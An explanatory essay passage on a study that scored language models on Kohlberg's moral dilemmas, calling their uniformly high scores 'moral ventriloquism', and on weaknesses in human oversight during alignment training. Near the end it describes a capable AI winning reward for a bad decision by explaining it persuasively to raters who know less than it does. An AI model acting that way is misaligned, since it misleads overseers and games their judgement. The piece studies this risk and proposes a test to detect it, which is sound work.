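In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models six moral dilemmas, including the one about Heinz and the drug, and collected more than 600 answers. Other language models then sorted the answers into Kohlberg's stages.

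| Stage | Language models | Typical adults, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Model size made little difference. The smallest model averaged stage 5.17, and no model averaged below 5. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, had no significant effect. From the smallest to the largest, the models showed nothing like the slow progression that Kohlberg's team found as boys grew up.

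Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to talk like mature moral thinkers without the development that usually comes first. Some models also seemed to give high-stage reasons for low-stage choices. The mismatch was largest in mid-sized models and smallest in two large ones trained to reason at length.

The scores are good evidence that Kohlberg's test can't show whether a model is kind, but weaker evidence that the models don't reason. Kohlberg scored reasons, not verdicts, so it is unclear what makes a choice "low-stage". Kasat and colleagues also treat the models' similar scores on all six dilemmas as a sign that the models ignore the details. But Kohlberg thought of a stage as a general way of thinking, so a consistent reasoner would get similar scores too.

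The researchers acknowledge that their explanation may be circular. Raters reward models for talking about rights and universal principles, and the same kind of talk scores at Kohlberg's highest stages. As a partial check, they point to a model tuned for programming, which had probably had less moral training. It used fewer moral terms, as they expected. But its average stage was 5.33, higher than GPT-4o's 5.22 and the 5.00 of a general model of similar size from the same family. That doesn't fit the idea that moral training produces the high scores.

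The people who reward AI systems during training have limits too. Voudouris and colleagues point out that alignment training involves human judgement at every stage, from choosing the data to overseeing the finished system. They identify five weaknesses in that judgement: it is biased and changes with the context; people disagree about values; they have limited attention; they find it hard to work out what would have happened otherwise; and they can't reliably check work beyond their own expertise.

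Parents have most of these weaknesses too. But for years they know far more than the child, so a mother can usually tell when her four-year-old's noble-sounding reason for taking the last biscuit is an excuse. Someone rating a capable AI's answers may know less about the subject than the AI does, and could easily reward a bad decision because the AI explained it well.

Kasat and colleagues suggest testing models on pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer recommends the wrong action. A model that had learned only the language of morality should tend to choose that answer. A model that could tell that the answer was wrong would at least have sound judgement, though it might still not care about the people involved.
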